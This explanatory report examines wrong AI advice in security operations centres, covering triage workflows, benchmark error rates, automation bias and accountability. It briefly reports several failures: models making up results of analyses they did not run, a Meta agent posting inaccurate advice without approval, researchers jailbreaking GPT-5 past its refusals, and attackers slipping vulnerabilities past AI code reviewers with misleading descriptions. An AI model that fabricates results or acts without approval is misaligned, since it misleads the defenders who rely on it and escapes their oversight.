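# Wrong AI advice in security operations: accountability, audit and liability

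## Security operations, AI advice and the parties involved

Security operations is the daily work of watching an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responding to them. The team that does this work is called a security operations centre (SOC). An organisation may staff its own SOC or hire a managed security provider, an outside firm that does this work for customers. SOC analysts increasingly ask AI systems whether an alert indicates an attack, what to shut down and how to fix a weakness. An AI adviser is any AI system whose output a defender uses to decide what to do, from a public chatbot to an agent that gathers evidence and proposes an action.

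AI advisers sometimes miss a threat by treating a real attack as harmless (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by treating harmless activity as an attack (a false positive). A person often acts on the mistake, and several companies may have contributed to it before that person saw it. Working out who should have caught the error and who bears its cost requires some knowledge of how a security operations center (SOC) handles an alert.

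### One alert, from detection to repair

Computers and networks produce a constant stream of events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computing system, even a single login attempt. Detection tools pick out the few events that may matter and add alerts about them to a queue. Some tools match activity against signatures of known attacks, and others model normal behaviour and flag departures from it (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*).

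*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one such alert from the SOC of a large university, where two researchers worked shifts as analysts during a 14-month study. A rule fired because a Windows computer had contacted a public website that shows visitors their own internet address. The site is harmless, but malware that steals information uses similar sites to report a victim's location, so the connection could be the first visible trace of an infection.

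The next step is triage, in which staff, usually junior, do a first sort of alerts into those to close and those to investigate. At the university, an analyst with an alert of this kind looks up the outside address in reputation services, then searches the SIEM (security information and event management system, a searchable store of logs from across the network) for the internal machine that made the connection. Address records link that machine to a device, and a registration portal links the device to a person. Each lookup depends on the one before, and each system has its own login and query format. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of the time on judgement. The analyst then writes and signs a closing report. In this case, the analyst closed the alert as harmless.

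If the evidence had pointed the other way, the alert would have gone to a more experienced analyst. That analyst works out the order of events, how the attacker got in and which other machines show signs of the same intruder. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search at this point leads a team to underestimate the incident, which then continues on machines nobody is watching.

Containment is action that stops an attack from spreading, such as isolating a server or locking an account. Because these steps also stop the owner from using the server or account, Nelson and colleagues want a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They note that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority over high-impact steps like shutting down a critical service. In remediation, staff then remove the cause by deleting the malware, patching the weakness or changing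 the setting that let the attacker in. The NIST guide places this work partly under "eradication" and partly under "recovery", which also includes restoring systems from clean backups and often takes weeks or months.

AI advice can enter at any of these steps, and the damage from a mistake depends on the step. If an alert is closed at triage on wrong advice, nobody carries out the later steps. Wrong advice to contain a threat can do harm even when no attacker is present.

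### How AI advice reaches the analyst

In the simplest arrangement, the analyst consults a general chatbot. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and 19 reported using public commercial services such as ChatGPT in their SOC. One of the 25 had to read a log from an unfamiliar Cisco wireless controller, so they gave the model the device's documentation and then the log. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a single organisation put to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common theme was understanding commands (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). Little of this involves asking for a verdict, but an explanation of a command can settle an analyst's view of an alert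 just as well. Such a chatbot has only the information the analyst pastes in. The conversation may also take place outside the employer's systems. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to enter it into ChatGPT.

An assistant built into a security product can draw on the data the product already collects. The analyst asks a question in ordinary language, and the assistant writes the database query or summarises the logs. Microsoft describes an agent for its Defender and Sentinel products that can work through about 100 megabytes of security data and answer analysts' questions about what it finds. Such an assistant has more context than a chatbot, but only what the product holds, which may not include a customer's maintenance calendar or the habits of its night shift.

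An agent goes further by conducting the investigation itself, then proposing an action for a person to approve. Banstola and colleagues built one for the university SOC that takes a ticket number, runs the sequence of lookups an analyst would run, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. All its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. The analyst can edit, question or discard the draft, and remains responsible for the decision.

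The agent's draft on the Windows computer was wrong. The alert text included, as background documentation, a link to a known sample of information-stealing malware. The agent described that sample as though it were on the machine, while also writing that the machine's records showed no matching activity. The analyst overruled it. Across 108 tickets, analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91%, agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In the other 34 tickets they deleted the action it had proposed, and they never added one of their own. These figures don't measure how accurate the advice was, because the six experienced analysts chose which alerts to bring to the agent and read its reasoning before deciding.

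### Where full automation begins

Full automation begins when an AI system's output takes effect before any person has decided on it. Some products already work this way. When Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies an alert as a false alarm, it resolves the alert without waiting for anyone. If it classifies the alert as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. The agent does this for phishing reports from users and, in a preview version, for some cloud and identity alerts. It records its reasons, and an analyst can change the classification later, but an alert it has wrongly closed is no longer in the queue where someone might notice it.

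Microsoft's automatic attack disruption isolates a device and the user accounts on it as soon as the software detects an attack by a human operator. Staff can see the action in a central log and release the device or account afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Smaller firms sell similar functions, such as an agent that the security company Blackpoint Cyber released in July 2026. It contains high-confidence identity threats on its own, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

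Practitioners disagree about how much incident response to automate. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that accidentally locking an account isn't serious, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated response too risky. They may both be right about different actions, because a server that a whole business depends on would have to be restored sooner. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, and recommend that staff still be able to choose and perform containment by hand.

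Many SOCs leave the decision to act on AI advice to a person. In *Machine Speed, Human Judgment*, the vendor's own account, Oppenheimer (2026) describes a SOC that Cisco and its subsidiary Splunk ran at a Cisco conference in 2026, where agents sped up triage and analysts kept the decisions on validation, escalation and response. Responsibility is hardest to place in arrangements like this one, because the person could have refused the advice but may have had neither the time nor the information to do so.

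### The chain of parties

Five parties can play a part in a single piece of AI advice that harms a sixth. The model developer trains the underlying language model, usually without knowing the networks on which people will use it. The product vendor builds the model into a security product and decides what data it receives and how its answers appear. The managed security provider, where there is one, configures the product, hires the analysts and sets their workload. The customer organisation owns the systems and knows best what is normal on them. The analyst makes the decision. The sixth party consists of outsiders, such as people whose personal data an attacker steals, who took no part in choosing the product or the provider.

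One organisation can fill several of these roles. At the university, the researchers built the agent on models that ran on a machine inside the SOC, so there was no outside vendor or managed provider. When an organisation hires a SOC, more parties are involved and contracts bind them. Nelson and colleagues describe a shared responsibility model in which the customer transfers some of its responsibilities and the contract should set out who does what, including whether the provider may take a step such as switching off a service on the customer's behalf. They also hold the organisation's leadership accountable for cybersecurity risk, so a company that outsources monitoring can still have to explain what the provider did. Practitioners are unsure who is ultimately responsible, and one security chief in the interviews named the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security and the vendor as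 candidates.

### Accountability, liability, assurance and audit trail

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whether or not a court is involved. A SOC manager who must tell the board why her team closed an alert is accountable for that decision, even if the alert turns out to be harmless.

Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. A managed provider is liable if a court orders it to compensate a customer for its losses. Accountability and liability can fall on different parties. An analyst may lose a job over a decision that only the employer has to pay for, and a company may pay damages even though nobody inside it has explained what went wrong.

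Assurance is evidence, gathered by testing, review or certification, that a system is fit for a stated use. Suppose a vendor tests its assistant on several hundred recorded attacks and counts how many it labels harmless. The count provides assurance about how the assistant triages similar attacks, but not about its advice on which server to isolate. A good result also does not settle who must explain or pay for a particular wrong answer.

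An audit trail is a set of records from which a third party can reconstruct what was advised, what was decided, by whom and on what evidence. The university SOC kept records that could form one. The agent's logs held every message, tool call and raw tool response, along with the model and the version of the instructions used in each run, and the ticketing system held the report that the analyst signed. Comparing the two showed what the agent had offered and what the analyst had signed. The ticket alone would have shown the decision but not the advice behind it. Nelson and colleagues add that the organisation must preserve the integrity and provenance of such records, which matters in any dispute because a reader must be able to tell where they came from and that nobody has altered them.

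### Two invented cases

The following two cases are invented. They involve the same freight company, the same managed security provider and the same AI assistant.

In Case A, an alert reports bulk file access on the freight company's systems at 02:10. The provider's assistant labels the activity a scheduled backup. The analyst on duty has 60 alerts waiting and closes this one in three minutes. The activity is actually an attacker's. Nine days later the company suffers a ransomware attack, in which malicious software locks files so that the attacker can demand payment. The attack costs the company 4 million euros and exposes the personal data of 8,000 people.

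In Case B, the assistant wrongly labels the company's dispatch server as compromised. The analyst accepts the advice and isolates the server, which stops freight operations for 14 hours at a cost of 600,000 euros. There is no attacker, and no data leaks.

The reverse of the confusion in Case A has occurred in practice. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fitted the pattern and the model had no information about the company's routines. A backup and a theft can look alike in the logs, so telling them apart in Case A depends on knowing whether the customer had a backup due at 02:10. It is unclear from the case whether the assistant or the analyst could have found that out. Time was short in any event, because the 60 waiting alerts would take three hours at three minutes each.

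Case A is a missed threat and Case B is a false alarm, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Most of the practitioners interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. On the invented figures that preference is reasonable, since one Case A costs the company as much as six or seven of Case B, not counting the harm to the 8,000. But it depends on a person making that check before isolating the server, and this step failed in Case B. Case A also takes longer to discover. The company notices a halted dispatch server within the hour, but the closed alert goes unnoticed for nine days, in which the provider may overwrite logs, the vendor may update the model, and the analyst may forget those three minutes.

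Both cases raise three questions for the company, its provider and anyone who later judges them. What assurance should the assistant have had before an analyst relied on it to recognise a backup or judge a server unsafe, and who should have asked for it? Who answers to the freight company and the 8,000 people for a decision the analyst made, under a workload the provider set, on advice the vendor supplied? What records would show what the assistant displayed, what the analyst looked at, and why the analyst accepted the advice?

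## How AI security advice goes wrong, and how often

Errors in AI security advice fall into five classes, according to what happens if someone follows the advice. A missed threat leaves an attacker free to continue, as in Case A. A false alarm sets off a response when there is no attack, as in Case B. Remediation advice can cause new damage or leave the original problem in place. An AI adviser can also cite something that doesn't exist, such as a vulnerability, command or software package. Some advice is sound for most networks but wrong for the one the analyst is defending.

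Published error rates cover missed threats and false alarms best, because researchers can test triage on recorded attacks, where they already know which alerts are real. Testing whether a recommendation suits a particular company requires knowledge of that company's systems, which a public test can't include.

### Missed threats and false alarms

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built SIABench, a benchmark that tests both triage and longer investigations. For triage, they ran two common intrusion detectors over public collections of laboratory network traffic, which produced 135 alerts, 55 from real attacks and 80 from harmless traffic. Each model received the text of an alert and a recording of the traffic, could run analysis tools on the recording, and had to decide whether the alert was genuine. Four of the study's 11 models were tested on triage.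 The table combines their results on the two traffic collections and adds their results on the investigations.

| Model | Attacks recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts recognised (of 80) | Investigations fully solved (of 25) | Average share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 | 8 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 | 5 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 | 1 | 49% |
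| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 | 1 | 33% |

The two stronger models made few triage errors, but even a low error rate matters when most alerts are harmless. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, 10 of them real attacks, and the error rates in the table hold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag nearly all the attacks, along with about 87 of the 990 harmless alerts. Roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be false, although an analyst would have fewer than 100 alerts to read instead of 1,000. GPT-5 would raise no false alarms but would miss about one attack in every 2,000 alerts.

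The sample is too small to support that comparison. A model that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless alerts could still raise false alarms on almost 4% of such alerts in the long run. GPT-5 missed three of 55 attacks, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The exercises also left out the kind of difficulty that arose in Case A, since no model needed to know a customer's backup schedule to answer correctly.

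### How an investigation fails

The investigation part of SIABench has 25 scenarios with 229 questions, which Jajodia and colleagues took from platforms that train junior analysts. The scenarios include ransomware, phishing and compromised servers. They rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. One original question asked which address was responsible for a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The new version asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. To answer the questions, the model planned a step, ran a command, read a summary of the output and planned the next step.

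Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions in an average scenario but got every question right in only eight of the 25 scenarios. With about nine questions per scenario, it would have completed about four if each answer had an independent 82% chance of being right. It completed twice as many because its errors were concentrated in certain scenarios. Some scenarios were harder, and an early error could also cause later ones. A model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a traffic recording can't answer the questions about what the PDF does. Jajodia and colleagues found that this dependence between questions was the leading cause of failure for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, followed by faulty commands.

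Shallow investigation was a bigger problem for the weaker models. When asked to find the source of a port scan, some picked the address that had sent the most packets, while stronger models looked for the pattern of a scan across many ports. A busy but harmless server could easily be the top sender, so the shortcut could raise a false alarm about that server and miss the machine running the scan.

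A confident wrong answer is harder to notice than a failure to answer, because it looks like a completed investigation. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, but in those cases the analyst at least knows that the work is unfinished. GPT-5 almost never gave up, but it answered 15% of the questions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11% wrongly and ran out of turns on another 5%.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of evidence. In memory forensics, the examination of a copy of a computer's working memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 87% of the questions in easy exercises but only a third of those in the single hard one. It found every sign of an attacker's initial scanning. On questions about how the attacker got in, it scored 71% and GPT-5 scored 67%. An analyst who accepts a wrong answer to those questions may secure the wrong entry point and leave the real one open.

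These results come from favourable conditions. The evidence was intact, the questions indicated what to look for, and published solutions to the exercises may have been in the model's training data. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the material to reduce that last problem and tested some models on newer exercises, where GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors on some of the main scenarios, which would have left a SOC analyst without advice. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to make it finish.

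Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both leading models with newer ones. Scores in the study rose quickly, from 58% for GPT-4o to 81% for GPT-5, so current models would probably do better. The figures still help show how an investigation fails. Many other benchmarks can't show this because they test single steps. CyberSOCEval, for example, includes multiple-choice questions about threat reports, according to Jajodia and colleagues, and doesn't require a model to investigate with tools.

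### Trust in a faulty tool

An AI adviser in a SOC often works from the output of other security tools, which can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models respond to such errors in code review. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, passes its findings to a model that decides whether the code is vulnerable.

Liu and Gao used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and the other with the fix. They gave the model each function with notes from the analyser, and changed only the notes. In some runs the notes were true. In others, they wrote a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. One false assurance was that line 12 checked a value before the program used it. Line 12 actually ended the function, which the model could have discovered by reading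 it.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions in the comparison when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms unexpectedly raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%. Unlike the assurances, the alarms prompted the model to examine the operation in question, where it found the check that was supposedly missing.

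Liu and Gao expressed this difference as an asymmetry score:

A = (P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes)) − (P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes))

Here P is the share of functions that receive the stated verdict. The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and measures how far false assurances push the model towards "safe". The second covers fixed functions and measures how far false alarms push it towards "vulnerable". A score of zero means the model follows both equally. If every answer contains a verdict, the brackets for deepseek-chat come to about 0.11 and −0.12, giving a score of about 0.23. The average over seven further models was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). In four of those seven, false assurances cut detection of real vulnerabilities by 13 to 19 percentage points.

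Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best such instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on a second. Liu and Gao had more success checking each note in a separate request to the model, then showing it which notes had failed the check. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

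In a small preliminary experiment, deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs when it worked without notes. It got only five or six pairs right when the analyser's findings came as a list of points to work through, because it tended to call a function safe once it had dealt with everything on the list.

How far these findings apply to a SOC is uncertain. All the models came from Chinese developers, the seven in the follow-up ran with reasoning switched off, and Liu and Gao invented the false notes. A reasoning version of one DeepSeek model wasn't misled, though it labelled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. But SOC tools often produce similar assurances, such as a clean malware scan or a label that marks a process as a scheduled backup. If the assistant in Case A relied on such a label, it may have stopped investigating for the same reason.

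Attackers may also be able to mislead an AI adviser by putting false assurances in the material it reads. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI review systems in production use by writing misleading descriptions of the code changes and refining them over repeated attempts. An AI adviser that reads logs and emails faces a similar risk, because they contain text that outsiders wrote.

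### Harmful or useless remediation

The best evidence about remediation advice comes from tests using questions ordinary people ask, which differ a good deal from a SOC analyst's work. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) collected 450 questions from Reddit about hacked accounts, malware, scams, harassment and similar problems. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, giving points for including necessary facts, avoiding harmful ones, and clarity and tone. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models five times and used another model to mark the answers.

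The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 87%. But 14% of responses scored below 65%, ranging from about 7% for GPT-5 to 36% for Qwen 3. A low score doesn't always mean dangerous advice, since responses also lose points for poor presentation. Even so, GPT-5 made 7% of the false or harmful statements that the experts had listed as ones to avoid, and Grok 4.20 made 13%.

One question was about copying a file into an encrypted vault and then deleting it securely. Responses explained the benefits of a vault but did not mention that the original file stays where it was. The average score on this question was 53%. The advice is useless because a user who follows every step believes the file is protected while an unprotected copy remains on the disk. A SOC would have the same problem if an analyst removed malware from a server but did not change the stolen password the attacker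 had used to get in.

Other advice was out of proportion to the problem. One model told a user who suspected a malware infection to "get rid of the device", although less drastic steps should come first. At work, this would also throw away evidence of how the attacker got in. Most models gave a victim of domestic abuse technical instructions for removing spyware. The instructions may have been correct, but they did not warn that suddenly removing the spyware could provoke violence.

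Newer models didn't always give better remediation advice. When Meiklejohn and colleagues compared versions of similar models, most scores fell by up to three points or rose by up to two. Qwen was the exception, gaining 16 points. A SOC therefore can't assume that a vendor's model update will improve remediation advice just because the new model does better on other tasks.

### Invented references and inconsistent answers

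A language model can describe a feature or command that doesn't exist as fluently as one that does. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 270 requests for advice, selected from the security and privacy questions in a large public collection of chatbot conversations. When asked whether Google Workspace automatically deletes inactive accounts, Llama 4 said that it does, which contradicts Google's documentation. An administrator who believed this answer might leave former employees' accounts open, expecting the software to delete them.

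The danger is greater when the invented item is something a defender will run or install. A command that doesn't exist usually produces an error message and wastes a few minutes. An invented software package is riskier because an attacker can publish malicious code under the same name and wait for someone to install it. In SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues also observed models making up the results of analyses they hadn't carried out. An invented result is harder to catch than an invented command because there is no error message, and the analyst must repeat the analysis to find out.

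Kim and colleagues gave each of the 270 requests to each model ten times. Three AI models scored the answers from 1 to 10 against checklists that the researchers had reviewed. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.67 and Llama 4 averaged 6.71. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7, labelled "good" on the scale, on 98% of the requests, compared with 47% for Llama 4. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores because two of the judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, had given their own answers the highest scores.

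Answers that scored well could still contradict each other. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe, one response stated that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, while another stated that it guarantees only encryption. Both scored at least 9 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 recommended strict permissions for private files on a Linux computer in one answer and kept the looser default settings in another.

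An analyst can catch some of these errors by asking the question twice, since contradictory answers show that something is wrong. But a model may also repeat the same mistake. Llama 4, the model with the lowest marks, was also the most consistent. Its ten answers broadly agreed on 97% of the requests, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These scores can't serve as error rates for a SOC. Both studies used questions from ordinary users, about problems such as banned social media accounts. A SOC analyst asks about logs and servers, and is better able to recognise a bad answer. But the analyst's questions are often harder, and a wrong answer can affect a whole organisation.

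### Right in general, wrong for this network

Some advice is wrong only because of where someone applies it. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article by the automation vendor Tines, gives a hypothetical example. A SOC detects suspicious activity on an account that software uses to process payments, and an AI agent recommends disabling the account. The agent may be right that an attacker controls it, but disabling it could stop customers from paying, and the agent's risk score doesn't show whether it would.

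The cause here is missing context. The logs record what the account did, but perhaps only another department knows which business processes depend on it. Missing context could also have mattered in Case B. Even if an attacker had compromised the freight company's dispatch server, someone would have needed to weigh the risk of leaving it connected against 14 hours without freight operations.

Outdated context can cause similar problems. Splunk's *When Should You Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks in the SOC?* describes an imaginary organisation that changes the service its employees use to log in. Its AI model still treats the old service as normal, so it classifies every login through the new one as abnormal and blocks it, and nobody can work. Splunk uses the example to argue against automatic blocking, but an analyst who approved the same recommendation without knowing about the change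 would cause the same stoppage.

The interviews with SOC practitioners include a real case of this type, in which a language model kept flagging a company's nightly backups as data theft. None of the benchmarks above would have revealed the problem, since it depended on that company's routine. A buyer would have to test for such problems on its own systems before relying on the product.

Security teams seem more cautious about advice that can interrupt the business. In a Tines survey published by Cybersecurity Dive, 64% of respondents used AI to detect threats and 26% used it to contain them. The survey covered only 70 people and Tines sells automation software, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

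### When people acted on wrong advice

A case at Meta in March 2026 shows how wrong technical advice from an AI agent can cause a security incident when a person acts on it. The Information first reported the case after seeing internal messages and an incident report. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was supposed to be visible only to the engineer, according to an account by The Verge in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

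An employee then followed the advice, which was inaccurate. As a result, for almost two hours, Meta staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed the incident and told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled".

According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, the company also emphasised that the agent had made no technical changes itself. The same is true whenever a person carries out an AI adviser's recommendation. It doesn't explain why the advice was wrong, or why it appeared where colleagues might assume the engineer had checked it. The agent posted the advice without the engineer's approval, which could have provided that check.

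This was engineering advice on a company forum, so it is only indirect evidence about security operations. The public record is also limited, and the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1471*, lists only one news report. Interviews with SOC practitioners add examples of wrong advice, but they can't show how often analysts follow it or what harm it causes.

A small number of public cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Companies have little reason to publicise them, and outsiders learned about this one because The Information saw internal documents. Missed threats like the one in Case A are particularly likely to stay hidden, because an investigator who finds the closed alert may not learn that the analyst closed it on an AI assistant's advice.

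## Deciding what a person must check, and whether checking works

Many organisations deal with the risk of wrong AI advice by requiring a person to approve it. This only helps if the person rejects wrong advice. People often fail to because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss problems it did not flag.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the analyst in Case B did by isolating a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. Case A has elements of both, since the analyst followed a wrong label that took the place of a warning.

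In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

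Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Average performance can improve while people get much worse at catching the machine's mistakes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) similarly reports that analysts using the investigation product Dropzone AI worked 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately. But the published summary doesn't mention any deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell from these figures how often analysts would have noticed it.

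Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight.

### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how security analysts respond to correct and incorrect advice from a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Experts first established the right answers for 93 emails reported by Microsoft staff, 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so analysts had no mistakes to catch.

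Bono therefore created some wrong verdicts. For a malicious email, he changed the agent's verdict to harmless and added an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. For example, he paired a message impersonating Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine one. He also made the agent appear to flag some harmless emails as malicious.

Each of 167 professional analysts then classified 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent's verdict was wrong on one malicious email and one harmless one. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

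- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations. The emails it had called malicious came first. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an AI system had sorted them.

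The table compares the aware and control groups.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, wrongly | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Malicious, wrongly | Accused the harmless email | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, correctly | Cleared the harmless email | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Malicious, correctly | Caught the malicious email | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |

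Each analyst saw one planted error of each kind, so the first row corresponds to 26 of 56 analysts in the aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. The aware group missed malicious emails wrongly labelled "harmless" nearly three times as often as the control group. For harmless emails wrongly labelled malicious, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, and notes that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. But more than half of the aware analysts still accepted the wrong malicious verdict, so their approval would be a weak safeguard in a situation like Case B.

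Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so Bono calculated how productive analysts would be if they reviewed only the rest. With a perfect agent and about 12% malicious emails, the aware group would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With 20% malicious emails and an agent that caught 80% of them (recall) and was correct in 80% of its malicious verdicts (precision), the aware group would have found 3.1 times as many. In both scenarios, about 83% of the gain came from analysts not having to review emails the agent had cleared, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

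Bono argues that SOCs should let the agent close these emails without review. Analysts who see that the agent judged an email harmless usually agree, so their review takes time and adds little protection. But the aware group caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, and the control group caught 83%. The same results could support keeping the review and hiding the verdict.

Bono also suggests that the gains do not reduce protection, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss. With the less accurate agent, the group in which emails were closed without review found 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 50 people.

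The trial has other limits. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and invented the errors himself. An agent's real mistakes may involve harder emails or less convincing explanations. The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference in misses. The aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the first five, when analysts may have been tired, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group could have helped separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but the published breakdown of errors omits that group.

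### What review catches in 1,000 emails

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails, 200 of them malicious, and its agent has 80% precision and recall. The agent labels 200 emails malicious, 40 of them wrongly. It labels the other 800 harmless, but 40 of those are malicious. Applying the trial's percentages to these 800 gives the following results.

| Handling of the 800 emails | Malicious emails missed | False alarms raised |
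|---|---|---|
| Close without review | 40 | 0 |
| Review with the verdict visible | about 18 | about 106 |
| Review at the control group's rates | about 7 | about 266 |

The last option catches about 12 more malicious emails than review with the verdict visible, but it raises 160 more false alarms, or roughly 14 for each extra catch. Leaving aside any difference in reading time, it is worthwhile if missing a malicious email costs more than 14 times as much as investigating a harmless one.

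Showing analysts the agent's verdict does not make them worse across the whole queue. If both groups also reviewed the 200 emails that the agent called malicious, the aware group's rates would produce about 38 misses and 128 false alarms in total, compared with about 36 misses and 285 false alarms at the control group's rates. But the aware group's misses include far more of the emails that the agent got wrong, which reviewers are there to catch.

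The same figures show that an analyst's approval proves little. Before review, 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts are wrong, and 2.7% of those an analyst approves are still wrong. For "malicious" verdicts, the error rate is 20% before review and about 13% among those approved. An auditor who finds an analyst's name on a decision can conclude that the advice was somewhat more likely to be right, but not that anyone tested it thoroughly.

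A SOC could not reproduce the control group's results only by removing the verdicts from the 800 emails. If analysts know that the agent cleared every email in the pile, they still know the verdict. The SOC would also have to mix in emails that the agent had flagged as malicious. Analysts may also be less alert when 5% of emails are malicious than when 20% are, as in the trial.

### When a check is worth its cost

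A simple rule can help decide which advice a person should check. Review pays when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and C is the cost of the review.

Suppose one in ten wrongly closed alerts leads to a loss of 4 million euros, as in Case A, and the rest do no harm, so the average cost is 400,000 euros. If a review costs 50 euros and catches errors at the aware group's rate of 0.54, it pays for itself when more than about 1 in 4,300 closures is wrong. At the control group's catch rate of 0.83, the threshold falls to about 1 in 6,600. The benchmark results for AI triage give no reason to expect error rates that low.

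The rule may justify Bono's policy for some emails. In his trial, the agent was wrong about one in 20 of the emails it labelled harmless. At that rate, a 50-euro review pays for itself only if the average missed email costs more than about 1,850 euros. Many phishing emails do no damage, so the average loss could be below that. But analysts in the trial spent only about two minutes on each email, and a check that short costs much less than 50 euros.

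C must also include the work created when a reviewer is wrong. The aware group rejected 14% of the agent's correct verdicts that an alert was harmless, and each rejection could start an unnecessary investigation. In a busy SOC, C also includes the delay to other alerts, such as the 60 waiting in Case A. Such a SOC can start with the alerts that have the largest p × q × L per minute of work.

The catch rate, q, depends on what the reviewer can see. In Case A, q may have been close to zero if the reviewer didn't have the freight company's backup schedule, in which case even a cheap review would have wasted money. A useful review procedure therefore specifies the evidence a reviewer must consult, and that evidence should come from a source other than the AI adviser's summary.

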